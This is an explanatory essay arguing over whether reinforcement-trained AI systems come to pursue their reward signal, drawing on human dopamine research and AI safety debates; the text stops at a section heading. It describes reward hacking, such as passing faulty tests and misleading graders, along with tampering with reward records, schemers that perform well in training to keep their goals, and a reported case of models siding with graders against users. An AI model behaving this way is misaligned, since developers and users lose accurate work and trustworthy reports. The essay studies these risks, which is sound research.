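# Humans and dopamine as evidence that the best-predicting signal need not become the goal

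## The argument from the human case and the claim it answers

In reinforcement learning, actions followed by reward become more likely in similar situations. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the idea to explain how animals learn, and engineers use it to train AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The reward signal is whatever carries the reward into the learning process, such as activity in certain brain cells or a number in a computer. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether a capable system that learns this way will come to pursue the signal itself rather than the work its developers wanted. Those who think it will argue that no other goal would earn as much reward in training. A common reply is that people's brains learn partly from a signal carried by the chemical dopamine, yet people spend their lives mostly on food, work, status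 and one another.

### Pizza with friends

Turner (2022) gives an everyday example in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Someone leaves work and goes for pizza with friends. The first bite tastes good, which triggers a reward signal in the brain. The brain then strengthens whatever led up to the bite, including the thought that an evening with friends would be fun, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, the routine of taking out a wallet at the till, and the movement that brings a slice to the mouth. The next evening the person is hungry, these thoughts and movements come a little more readily.

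After many such evenings, the person could want the taste, the company, the pleasure of eating, or the brain signal. On an ordinary night all four occur together, so a person who cared only about the signal would order the same pizza as a person who cared only about the friends. The two would choose differently if the friends cancelled, or if a surgeon offered an electrode that produced the signal without the pizza.

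Most of the dispute's terms apply to this case. Reward, in the technical sense, is the quantity a learning process uses to determine what to strengthen; nobody has to feel it or want it. Reinforcement is the strengthening that results. Credit assignment is the process that determines which thoughts, cues or actions are strengthened. For the diner, these might be the thought of friends, the smell at the shop door, or both. The policy is the learned part of a system that chooses its actions. In a language model, it is the trained network that produces the text, and in the diner, loosely, the habits and inclinations that led to the shop.

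An agent's goal is what it chooses for its own sake when it can have that thing without the things that usually come with it. Only unusual cases can identify the goal, because the candidates usually occur together. Turner's essay uses a similar test to define a "reward optimizer", which reliably picks reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. For example, it would choose the signal without pizza over pizza without the signal.

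Wireheading is obtaining the reward signal directly, without the events in the world that normally cause it. The diner would do this with the electrode, and an AI system would do it by overwriting its own score. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the host describes wireheading as a system hijacking the immediate source of reward instead of the more distant source that people care about.

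Reward changes the policy after the action, and this doesn't require the policy to think about reward. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens what was active in the robot at the time, such as spotting rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that any sensible creature would want. Turner also describes how reward could become a goal. If the diner had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment could strengthen that thought, and over time the diner would come to act more for the sake of reward.

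### Why training might favour the signal

The argument that AI systems will pursue the reward signal rests on how training selects among policies, or ways of choosing actions, and doesn't need the pleasant associations of the word "reward". Developers train modern AI systems with gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network in many small steps, each in a direction that should bring more reward. Policies that earn slightly more reward gradually displace those that earn slightly less. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Turner's essay that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore come to select the reward-seeking policy.

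Christiano has also described the point as a causal chain. The system does the task, people think that it did the task, they give it a high reward, and training keeps the policy that earned the reward. Each step follows only imperfectly from the one before. People sometimes overlook good work and sometimes approve of bad work that looks good, so a system that aims only to do the task loses reward whenever they misjudge it. A system that aims for their approval avoids that loss, but still loses reward when the recorded reward differs from their opinion, for example because of a fault in the scoring software. Goals further along the chain leave fewer of these losses, and a system that aims at the reward itself has none.

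Small errors in training can favor a system that wants reward. Suppose a developer trains a coding system on 1,000 problems, with automated tests to check each answer, and 20 of the problems have faulty tests that only a wrong program can pass. A system that wants to write correct programs can pass at most 980, while an equally skilled system that wants to pass the tests can pass all 1,000. Suppose a second AI model also scores the answers for quality and gives higher scores to code with long comments. A system that wants only to pass the tests misses those extra points, but one that wants the highest total score collects them. The developer did not intend to reward a desire for reward, but made small errors of the sort that every large training effort contains, and all of them favor a system with that desire.

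Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company, Magma, and an AI system, Alex, that learns how its own training works. Once Alex understands this, its most successful strategy is to do whatever earns reward, including misleading the people who score it. Cotra separates this prediction about behaviour from any claim about motive, since Alex might seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

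Turner's essay contains three replies to the selection argument. First, the argument would also imply that people's overriding aim is to leave descendants, since evolution selected our ancestors for doing so. People did not end up with that overriding aim, so selection for something does not by itself produce agents that pursue it. Second, selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system receives reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place is the only red object around, then it is selected just as strongly for reaching that place and for reaching red objects. Third, a system that already wants something else has a reason to avoid wireheading. An intelligent robot that wants rubbish put away can foresee that pressing its own reward button would teach it to care about the button, and that less rubbish would then get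 put away, so it leaves the button alone. This reply depends on the other goal forming first, which Turner expects, and Turner thinks it explains why people usually do not wirehead.

The reply about things that accompany reward holds only if they always accompany it. Christiano answered that a system would plausibly learn "complete the task" instead of "get reward" only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, made the same point about training in which human ratings supply the reward, where a system can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. The strongest version of the selection argument is therefore that pursuing a rival goal earns as much reward as pursuing the signal wherever the two coincide, but in any realistic training each rival will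 sometimes diverge from the signal and lose reward.

The ordinary remedy for a system that learns the wrong thing is more varied training, but this works badly against a system that aims at its grader, meaning the person, program or model that scores its output during training. One well-known game-playing system learned to run to the right through a level instead of collecting the coin that its reward depended on, and its developers could fix that by training it on levels with the coin elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explain that no such fix is available against a grader-seeking system. However varied the training, such a system behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, and it scores higher where the grader makes a mistake.

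The question is no longer hypothetical. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and found that they increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as the run went on. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misbehaviour across current AI systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly close to a drive to perform well in training and evaluation.

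### Other goals that earn as much reward

Even by itself, selection can favor goals other than the signal. A way of reasoning called the behavioral selection model shows this with a diagram of causes and effects. In the coding system's case, its actions affect whether the tests pass and how the scoring model rates the answer. Those two results determine the reward, and the reward determines whether the pattern of thought behind the actions keeps its influence when people use the system after training. That influence has further effects, such as money earned or power gained. To judge how well a motive would survive training, one finds its goal on the diagram and asks whether an agent pursuing that goal would also cause the motive to be kept.

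Three kinds of motive could lead an AI to earn high reward in training. One aims at reward or something very close to it, such as continued influence over the system's behaviour. Another aims at something beyond the end of training. For example, an AI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would have reason to earn high reward now so that training left that motive intact and people later gave it work to do. Researchers call such an AI a schemer. During training it may behave exactly like an AI that wants reward for its own sake, though it values reward only as a means.

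The remaining family is a patchwork of narrow motives. A system might want tests to pass, including the faulty ones, and separately want to please the scoring model, in the right proportions. In the invented example, a system with these two motives earns every available point without caring about the total. A motive can also be limited to one setting, such as coding tasks or conversation. When training introduces a new kind of task, a patchwork has no motive for it, whereas an agent that wants reward in general can work out what to do. Each new kind of task therefore gives training another chance to strengthen the general motive. If developers use only a handful of scoring methods, training may never introduce enough new kinds of task for this to matter.

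Suppose an AI wants a high number in the file where the developers record its rewards. As long as it can raise that number only by doing well on the tasks, training preserves this motive. If the AI learns to edit the file without changing the reward that training uses, acting on the motive no longer earns reward, even though the recorded number is right next to the reward signal on the diagram.

Predicting an AI's goals also takes more than knowing which goals would survive training. Most current language models first learn to predict human text, and later reinforcement starts from the habits they formed there. A behaviour that would earn high reward brings none if the system never tries it. Developers also test systems before release and retrain those that misbehave, which makes an AI that openly does anything for reward a less likely outcome. The selection argument is therefore a stronger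 reason to take signal-seeking seriously as a possibility than to expect it over other outcomes.

The phrase "the signal" is also imprecise. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares two employees. One tries to build the widgets that the company wants. The other tries to get a good performance review, and builds the same widgets because the review rewards them. An AI like the second employee aims at the reward process, but that process has several stages, from observing the behaviour to changing the network, and Carlsmith allows that its edges are blurry. The AI might care about the number a real computer will record, which would give it a fairly clear reason to tamper with the computer. Or it might care about what a certain set of evaluators would think if they looked, and then it is less clear what it would do. Carlsmith also expects that real systems may mix motives, caring partly about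 the task, partly about reward and partly about something else. Similarly, the diner might care a good deal about friends and a little about the pleasure of eating.

### People as a counterexample

Ngo raised the human case in reply to Cotra in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the Alignment Forum. He expects reward to be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and far removed from what a system directly observes. He compares this with people, who care very little about how the reward centres of their brains connect to the rest. Where they do want to affect those connections, it is because they care about things that are much easier to observe, such as pain and pleasure. In the discussion below the post, Turner made the argument more explicit. He noted that many animals, prominently including humans, learn by reinforcement, and that humans care about many things in the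 world besides the signals that update their minds. He argued that this is more likely if reinforcement learning tends to produce creatures that care about the world than if it does not.

For the argument to answer the selection argument in its strongest form, it needs four premises.

1. The brain learns by reinforcement, from a signal that dopamine carries.
2. That signal tracks reinforcement more closely than anything outside the brain does.
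3. Most people do not have the signal as their main goal.
4. People resemble trained AI systems in the respects that matter.

Nobody in the exchange between Turner and Christiano held that people learn by reinforcement alone. Turner's account also includes learning by prediction, genetically determined wiring, and regularities in the environment. But the argument does require reinforcement to play a large part in forming what people want. If most human desires came from some other source, the fact that people do not chase dopamine would be weak evidence about what reinforcement does.

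The argument from the human case depends on a premise about tracking that often goes unstated. According to the selection argument, learners will pursue whatever best predicts their reinforcement. People are a test of that claim only if the dopamine signal predicts their reinforcement better than pizza, friends or money do. One quick reason to think it does is that pizza and friends sometimes disappoint, whereas the signal is present every time learning happens, provided that outside events change the learner only through it. Whether dopamine has that role is a complicated question in neuroscience, because the best-known dopamine signal appears to reflect the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the brain expected.

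The premise is about what people mainly want. Turner grants that some people strongly value the reward signal itself and that many seem to value it weakly. The premise allows for both, as long as such wants do not dominate most lives. Pleasure makes the premise harder to judge. A person who eats pizza for pleasure wants something inside the head, which seems closer to the signal than pizza is. But pleasure and the dopamine signal may be different things, and Turner's essay does not settle how they are related.

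The argument assumes that people and AI systems are similar enough for a conclusion about people to apply to AI systems, and critics attack this premise most. Christiano, for example, thinks that evolution shaped human desires in ways that have no counterpart in AI training.

This argument is easily confused with the one from evolution. In the evolutionary argument, natural selection stands in for training and descendants stand in for reward, and what people want differs from what selection favoured. In the argument from dopamine, training is one brain's learning over a lifetime, and reward is whatever that brain treats as rewarding, including food, sex and friendship. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, raised the difference in the comments on Turner's essay, asking why genetic fitness had come up in a discussion of learning within a lifetime. The two arguments can fail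 separately, because people might be poor at pursuing descendants but excellent at pursuing their own reward signal.

### A modest conclusion and a bold one

Writers draw two conclusions from these premises, one much stronger than the other. The weaker conclusion is that the signal need not become the goal, since a learner can go through a lot of reinforcement and end up wanting other things. The stronger conclusion is that the signal usually will not become the goal, so developers should expect AI systems to pursue things in the world unless something unusual happens in training.

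A single clear case is enough for the modest conclusion. If the first three premises hold for people, then reinforcement from a closely tracking signal does not always produce signal-seekers, so signal-seeking is not a law of learning. Extending this conclusion to AI systems requires only a little of the fourth premise, because the conclusion asserts only a possibility. Byrnes recommended a claim of about this strength. He said in a comment that if he were writing Turner's essay, he would limit it to a more specific class of learning systems that includes the human brain, and would weaken the claim that an agent won't try to maximize reward to the claim that it won't *necessarily* try.

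The human case does not easily support the bold conclusion. Billions of people do not organise their lives around dopamine, but their brains share roughly the same design and built-in rewards, so they are closer to one observation than to billions. Inferring what usually happens from that observation requires a reason to think the human outcome is typical of reinforcement learners. Turner's essay bases the bold conclusion mainly on an account of how reinforcement works, and is more cautious about the human evidence. It treats the people who do value the signal strongly as the best remaining evidence that an AI could come to do so, and concludes that such an AI is possible but not the overwhelmingly likely default.

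Ngo's position falls between the two. He allows that a system might come to have reward as its goal if training went on long enough, but questions whether this would happen before the system was capable enough for the matter to be settled some other way. Cotra put the chance that an AI comes to care about some version of reward at roughly 50%. Christiano found Ngo's objections more persuasive against certainty than against a probability of about 50%. Cotra's estimate is consistent with the modest conclusion but not with the bold one. Anyone who accepts the bold conclusion also has to show that people are typical of reinforcement learners rather than a special case.

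## What dopamine signals and how closely it tracks reinforcement

The first two premises of the argument from the human case are that the brain learns by reinforcement from a dopamine signal, and that this signal tracks reinforcement more closely than anything outside the brain does. Some neurons release dopamine to influence others. Most of the dopamine neurons that matter here lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They are few, but their fibres reach many regions, including the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. A short burst of firing can therefore affect learning across much of the brain at once, much as a training program uses one reward number to adjust a whole network.

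### Recordings from monkeys

By the mid-1990s researchers had several reasons to connect dopamine with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects, rats press bars to stimulate dopamine pathways, and rats learn more slowly to press a bar for food when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. None of this showed what dopamine neurons do from moment to moment. Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared recordings of single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys with a formula from computer science in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

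In one task a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and a drop of fruit juice followed. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared. The neurons now fired at the light, and the juice no longer changed their firing. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing visible happened then, so the drop must have depended on the monkey's expectation.

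Apple and juice produced similar bursts of firing in dopamine neurons, while a puff of air to the hand or a salty drop in the mouth produced none. New objects also set off bursts, but usually for only a few presentations. These responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. Their firing matched the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrived and the reward the monkey expected. If the neurons had simply registered reward, they would have fired at every drop of juice.

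### The temporal-difference error

The formula comes from temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of the total reward that will follow from each moment. At each step it compares what it expected with what it now has reason to expect:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at this step, V(now) is the learner's estimate before the step, and V(next) is its estimate after. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the prediction error. The learner then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one by adding αδ to V(now), where α is the learning rate.

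Suppose the juice is worth 10 units, α is 0.2, and γ is 1. The monkey cannot predict when the light will come on, so the value of waiting for it stays close to zero, and we can treat it as exactly zero. On the first trial the light has no value to the monkey yet, so the error when it comes on is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. When the juice arrives, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the learner raises the value of the light by a fifth of that, to 2. On the second trial the light produces a small positive error of 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, and the error when the juice arrives falls to 10 + 0 − 2 = 8.

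| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Second | 2 | +2 | +8 |
| Third | 3.6 | +3.6 | +6.4 |
| After long training | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 10 | +10 | −10 |

The first, fourth and fifth rows reproduce the recordings, with a burst at the juice, then a burst at the light, then a drop when the juice fails to come. That drop also lowers the estimated value of the light, from 10 to 8 after a single omission, and repeated omissions would bring it back to zero.

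The example treats the wait between light and juice as one step. Schultz and colleagues divided it into many steps, each with its own adjustable weight, so that their model could time the drop correctly. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain tracks time in this way, and critics have raised this problem ever since.

Later monkey experiments tested the match in finer detail. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* reports an experiment that first used two monkeys' choices to work out how much they valued different amounts of juice. The monkeys then received up to 12 different amounts at unpredictable moments. Their dopamine responses closely followed their valuations, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps and rewards, in which the dopamine bursts followed the difference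 between the total future reward and the monkey's prediction of it.

### Whether the bursts cause learning

Dopamine neurons could fire in a pattern that matches prediction errors without that firing teaching the animal anything. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* with optogenetics, which uses light from an implanted fibre to make chosen neurons fire. They used blocking, the failure to learn about a new cue when an earlier cue already predicts the reward. Rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water. Then, for four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and the sugar water followed as before. The sound already predicted the sugar water, so there should have been no prediction error, and rats normally learned little about the lamp.

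In one group of rats, the researchers made dopamine neurons fire for a second each time sugar arrived during those four days. If a burst acts as a prediction error, this false error should have taught the rats about the lamp. When the lamp appeared alone the next day, these rats spent more time at the sugar port than two comparison groups did. One comparison group received the same pulses of light but lacked the protein that makes neurons respond to them. The other group's dopamine neurons were stimulated, but between trials. The difference was clear the first time the lamp appeared and weaker over three presentations.

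The researchers also tried to prevent unlearning. They replaced the sugar with plain water in one test and withheld it altogether in another. Most rats soon lost interest in the sound that had announced it, but rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated when the sugar was due kept going to the port. Some of the effect remained a day later without stimulation. The stimulation did not fully preserve their earlier behaviour, perhaps because the artificial burst only partly cancelled the natural drop in firing or because other circuits suppress useless habits.

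*Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* reports that briefly stimulating dopamine neurons to imitate their response to a natural reward is enough to reinforce an action. Silencing these neurons has the opposite effect and imitates a disappointing outcome, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026).

The dopamine burst at a cue also seems to drive learning. Sixteen rats learned that a visual cue meant food, and then heard two different sounds, each followed by that cue but no food. Rats would normally start going to the food port at both sounds, because each predicts a cue they associate with food. Experimenters silenced the dopamine neurons as the cue began, but only after one of the sounds. The rats later spent less time at the food port when they heard that sound than when they heard the other.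 The same silencing did not undo blocking (the failure to learn about a new cue when the reward is already expected) in these rats, so it had not simply erased their expectation of food. The burst seems to have acted as an error signal that taught the rats about whatever came before it. The formula uses such errors to pass value back from juice to light, and from light to anything that predicts the light.

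Direct measurements of dopamine in people are rare because they require brain surgery. Kenneth Kishida and colleagues measured rapid changes in dopamine in the striatum of 17 patients with Parkinson's disease as they placed bets in an investment game. The changes combined the prediction error with a comparison between what the patient had won or lost and what a different bet would have brought. A patient who bet too cautiously and won only a little could therefore show a fall in dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa count this study among those that replicated the prediction-error finding in other species, but it supports a more complicated error than the one in the formula. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so healthy people may differ.

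### Other accounts of the signal

Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference account considerably or to abandon it. Costa has led some of the experiments that challenge the account, but many others in the field also think it needs at least some repair. The rival accounts matter to the argument from the human case mainly because they imply different things about reinforcement. If dopamine strengthens things for reasons other than reward, it is a less exact counterpart of an AI system's reward signal.

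Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an animal learns by looking back from a reward to find its cause, rather than by predicting forward from cue to reward, as the standard view holds. In their account, dopamine marks an event as important enough to look back from. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay from Namboodiri's laboratory in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, compares this to a person who falls ill after a meal at a new restaurant, thinks back over the day, and avoids the restaurant from then on. The standard model implies that dopamine responses to repeated, unannounced drops of sugar water should shrink. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* reports that the researchers found the responses grew, and that their own model did better in all 11 of their tests.

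Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, answered with an experiment on mice. An odour was followed by water 75% of the time. When the researchers added extra water between trials without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the original odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When another odour announced the extra water, their licking hardly changed and the dopamine response shrank much less. The usual measures of how strongly the original odour was linked to water, whether from odour to water or from water back to odour, were the same in both arrangements, so they could not explain the difference. A temporal-difference model could explain it if the model also estimated the value of the time between trials. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the odour signals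 a smaller improvement over waiting.

The looking-back account has since gained support from the timing of learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone meant sugar water. One group waited about a minute between trials and needed 94 trials on average to learn. The other waited ten minutes and needed 8.8, so both groups learned in about the same total training time. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Standard temporal-difference models treat the learning rate as a free parameter and don't predict this relationship between reward spacing and learning. The looking-back model does, because in it learning happens at each reward and rarer rewards get more weight. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated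 retrospective learning*, from the same side of the dispute, tests whether forgetting one cue depends on the dopamine response to rewards that follow a different cue.

On either account, an outcome that matters to the animal triggers dopamine release, and the dopamine determines what the animal learns about the preceding events. The dispute is about how the brain assigns credit, and it is a weaker objection than it might seem to the claim that dopamine closely tracks reinforcement.

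A larger problem would arise if dopamine controlled only the speed of learning. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) followed nine thirsty mice from their first encounter with a tone and sweetened water. The mice gradually became quicker to collect the water. The size of a mouse's dopamine response to water in the first 100 trials was related to how quickly it collected water hundreds of trials later, but not to its later dopamine response to the tone. A prediction error should also have shrunk as the mice learned, but the response to water did not shrink significantly.

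Coddington and colleagues explained this with a model that learns actions directly, without first learning values. A separate signal, based on how slowly the mouse reached the water, sets the direction in which its behaviour should change, and dopamine sets the size of each change. In a simplified version, the two are multiplied. If the other signal calls for a change of 4 units, a dopamine level of 0.5 yields a change of 2 in the same direction, and a level of 0.1 yields 0.4. A version in which dopamine carried the error performed worse than the full model, and the results of stimulating dopamine neurons also favoured the account in which dopamine controls the speed of learning.

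If this is right, dopamine would still indicate when reinforcement is strong, but a learner that sought more dopamine would not necessarily improve at the task. The evidence comes mainly from the early learning of one simple skill. A dopamine response to an expected reward is also not decisive, since a mouse may know that water is coming without knowing exactly when. Still, *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* reports the same kind of response to expected rewards in other thirsty mice. It also reports drops in dopamine when rewards are missing, which fit the standard account well.

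Some dopamine signals appear to be unrelated to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of sound was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear end of that region, rose when the mice moved. The rise became smaller as each sound came to predict the movement that followed. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the movement became less predictable and the rise grew again. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the dopamine response. They called the signal an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it usually does in that situation.

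Stimulating these dopamine fibres made mice more likely to repeat the action they had just taken after a particular sound. Dopamine there seems to strengthen an action simply because the animal took it, which helps to form habits. In the ventral striatum, nearer the front, dopamine in the same mice followed the familiar pattern of reward prediction error. In computer models, the habit signal was not enough for learning which actions were rewarding, but it could stabilise those already learned through the reward signal. A habit that began with pizza could therefore keep getting stronger after the pizza was no longer a surprise.

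Dopamine also helps animals learn facts that involve no reward. In *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) studied rats learning that one neutral event led to another, such as a sound followed by a different sound. If food later follows the second sound, a rat that learned the sequence will look for food when it hears the first. Artificial bursts of dopamine were enough to produce this learning in conditions that normally prevent it, and the learning failed without natural bursts. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which dopamine stimulation during training did not make cues valuable in themselves. The rats learned what each cue led to, whether or not that was a reward.

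Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, then measured natural dopamine release during both kinds of learning. In two parts of the striatum, release tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. On this evidence, dopamine often signals surprise in general, which an animal uses to improve its picture of the world. It resembles the error that trains a language model to predict text as much as it resembles the reward that later trains the model to produce answers a grader rates highly.

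In defense of the reward account, Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues suggest that each dopamine neuron receives information about only some features of the world, such as movements or sights, and that the errors of the whole population add up to a reward prediction error. Namboodiri objects in The Transmitter that researchers can rescue the theory from almost any result by adjusting it for each experiment. The essay's example is the gradual rise in dopamine that sometimes occurs as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. In the original model, an error near the goal would raise the estimated values of earlier steps until the dopamine rise disappeared. A modified model keeps the rise by making estimated value increase more and more steeply near the goal.

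New results both support and contradict the standard account. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* reports that when mice searched for water in a place where it became less likely over time, later, less likely rewards produced larger dopamine bursts, as the standard account predicts. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* describes some dopamine neurons in rats that contradict the account, firing more when an expected reward fails to arrive and less when an unexpected one appears. The standard account works best in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, but it is incomplete even there.

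### Three candidates for the brain's reward signal

Everyday talk about dopamine confuses reward with prediction error. In the formula, reward, r, is an input and the prediction error, δ, is the output. If the standard account is roughly right, a dopamine burst corresponds to δ. An AI system's reward corresponds to r, which in the brain is primary reward, meaning whatever the brain treats as rewarding without learning to, such as sweetness or relief from pain.

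AI training also has a counterpart of δ. In one common method, a language model answers the same question several times, and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average and weakens those that score below it. Training strengthens an answer that scores 7 if the average is 5, and weakens it if the average is 8. The reward is 7 in both cases, but the difference from the average directly sets the size of the change.

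Primary reward is part of the brain's response to food, so it is distinct from the food itself. Dopamine responses to a food fall as soon as the animal stops valuing it, and the monkeys' responses to juice tracked how much they valued it rather than its volume. Dopamine neurons receive input from many brain regions, so primary reward may not have a single location, as a score stored in a computer does. A person could still, in principle, aim at primary reward by trying to produce the brain's response to sweetness without sugar.

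Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argue that dopamine is separate from felt pleasure. They distinguish "liking", the pleasure of receiving a reward, from "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues that predict them. In their experiments, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum no longer sought food and would have starved if they had not been fed by tube. But when sugar water was put in their mouths, they still licked their lips as other rats do. Human infants react the same way, and researchers use the reaction as a sign of pleasure. Berridge and Robinson think dopamine produces wanting, while liking depends on other chemicals, including the brain's own opioids, acting in small areas of the brain.

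An experiment by Steinberg and colleagues fits this separation. They gave rats two flavours of sugar water that the animals liked equally, and stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons while the animals drank one of the flavours. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, although the same sort of stimulation had taught other rats about the lamp. Preference is an indirect measure of pleasure, but if a burst of dopamine were a strong pleasure, the rats should have shown some preference for the flavour paired with it.

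Wanting and prediction error also differ in when they affect behavior. A prediction error changes what the animal will do next time, while wanting affects what it does now. Dopamine may do both, and Schultz and colleagues already allowed that it might both signal changes in neural connections and influence choice directly. Berridge and Robinson question its role in learning, partly because their dopamine-depleted rats could still learn to dislike a sweet taste after it had made them ill. At least some learning about what is good and bad can therefore happen with very little dopamine.

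The three candidates are distinct in the pizza example. Primary reward is the brain's built-in response to the fat and salt. The dopamine burst comes when the evening turns out better than expected, so it might come at the friend's text message rather than at the first bite. Pleasure is what the diner feels while eating. A person who eats for pleasure is therefore not pursuing dopamine, and perhaps not exactly primary reward either, since nobody has shown that the feeling is the same thing as the quantity used in learning.

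### What a seeker of prediction errors would do

Suppose someone did want prediction errors. In the table, the two errors in each rewarded trial add up to 10, the value of the juice. When γ is 1, the errors over any trial add up to the total reward minus the value the learner assigned to the start. So as long as that starting value stays fixed, an agent that wants the largest total error will make the same choices as an agent that wants the most reward.

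Total prediction error differs from total reward because learning changes the starting value. If the light always came on at noon, a monkey that knew this would assign a value of 10 to the moments before noon, and neither the light nor the juice would produce an error. A perfectly accurate V(now) equals the average of r + γV(next), so the average error is zero whatever the agent does. The agent can then raise its total error only by making its predictions less accurate. For example, a person who wanted prediction errors would try to forget about payday so that the money came as a surprise.

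An agent that wanted only dopamine bursts, and did not mind the drops, would gamble even when a sure reward was worth more. Suppose it can choose between a sure 10 units and a coin toss for 16 or nothing, which is worth 8 on average. Once it knows the odds, the sure reward produces no prediction error, while the coin toss produces a burst of 8 half the time, so the agent chooses the coin toss. It would also leave its favourite restaurant as soon as the food became reliably good. Most people enjoy some surprises, but they also return to restaurants they know are good.

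The selection argument for AI systems holds that training favours policies that choose whatever leads to reward. Prediction errors drive this selection, but it doesn't favour seeking the errors themselves. Suppose one pizza shop reliably gives a diner 10 units of reward and another gives 6, and the diner, who visits each equally often, expects 8. Visits to the better shop produce an error of +2 and visits to the other produce −2, so the diner drifts towards the better shop. Once the diner goes only there and expects 10, the errors disappear, but the diner continues to get the higher reward. Learning has selected the habit that earns the most reward. People's lack of interest in dopamine bursts is therefore weak evidence against the selection argument, which never implied that they would seek prediction errors.

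There is good evidence that dopamine bursts in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum track learning about reward more closely than the reward itself does. The same drop of juice teaches a monkey a great deal on the first day and almost nothing after long training, and the burst changes accordingly. The claim doesn't hold for dopamine in general, because dopamine elsewhere strengthens habits regardless of reward, and some learning needs little dopamine. The claim also concerns the wrong quantity for a comparison with an AI system's reward.

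The argument from the human case depends on the version of the claim that concerns primary reward. In this version, the brain's response to sweetness, warmth or company determines the direction of reward learning more reliably than any particular food or friend does, because those things reinforce behaviour only when they produce that response. This follows if the formula is even roughly right, though experimenters have measured dopamine bursts far more directly than primary reward. Relying on this version also makes the premise about people's goals harder to establish, because a great many people want sweetness, warmth and relief from pain, while few want dopamine.

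## Whether people want the things themselves or the reward they bring

Few people would say that they live for a signal in the brain, but that is not enough to establish the third premise of the argument from the human case, because someone could seek out pizza and friends purely for the reward they bring without describing it that way. Ordinary behaviour cannot show which of these people want, because a meal usually brings the food, the pleasure and the brain's response together. A choice in which people could have one without the others might show it, but such choices are rare in everyday life, so philosophers have invented some.

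Most of the hypothetical choices are about pleasure, or experience in general, rather than primary reward. Pleasure may differ from the quantity the brain learns from, but it is the closest thing to that quantity that people can recognise and give an opinion about.

### Nozick's experience machine

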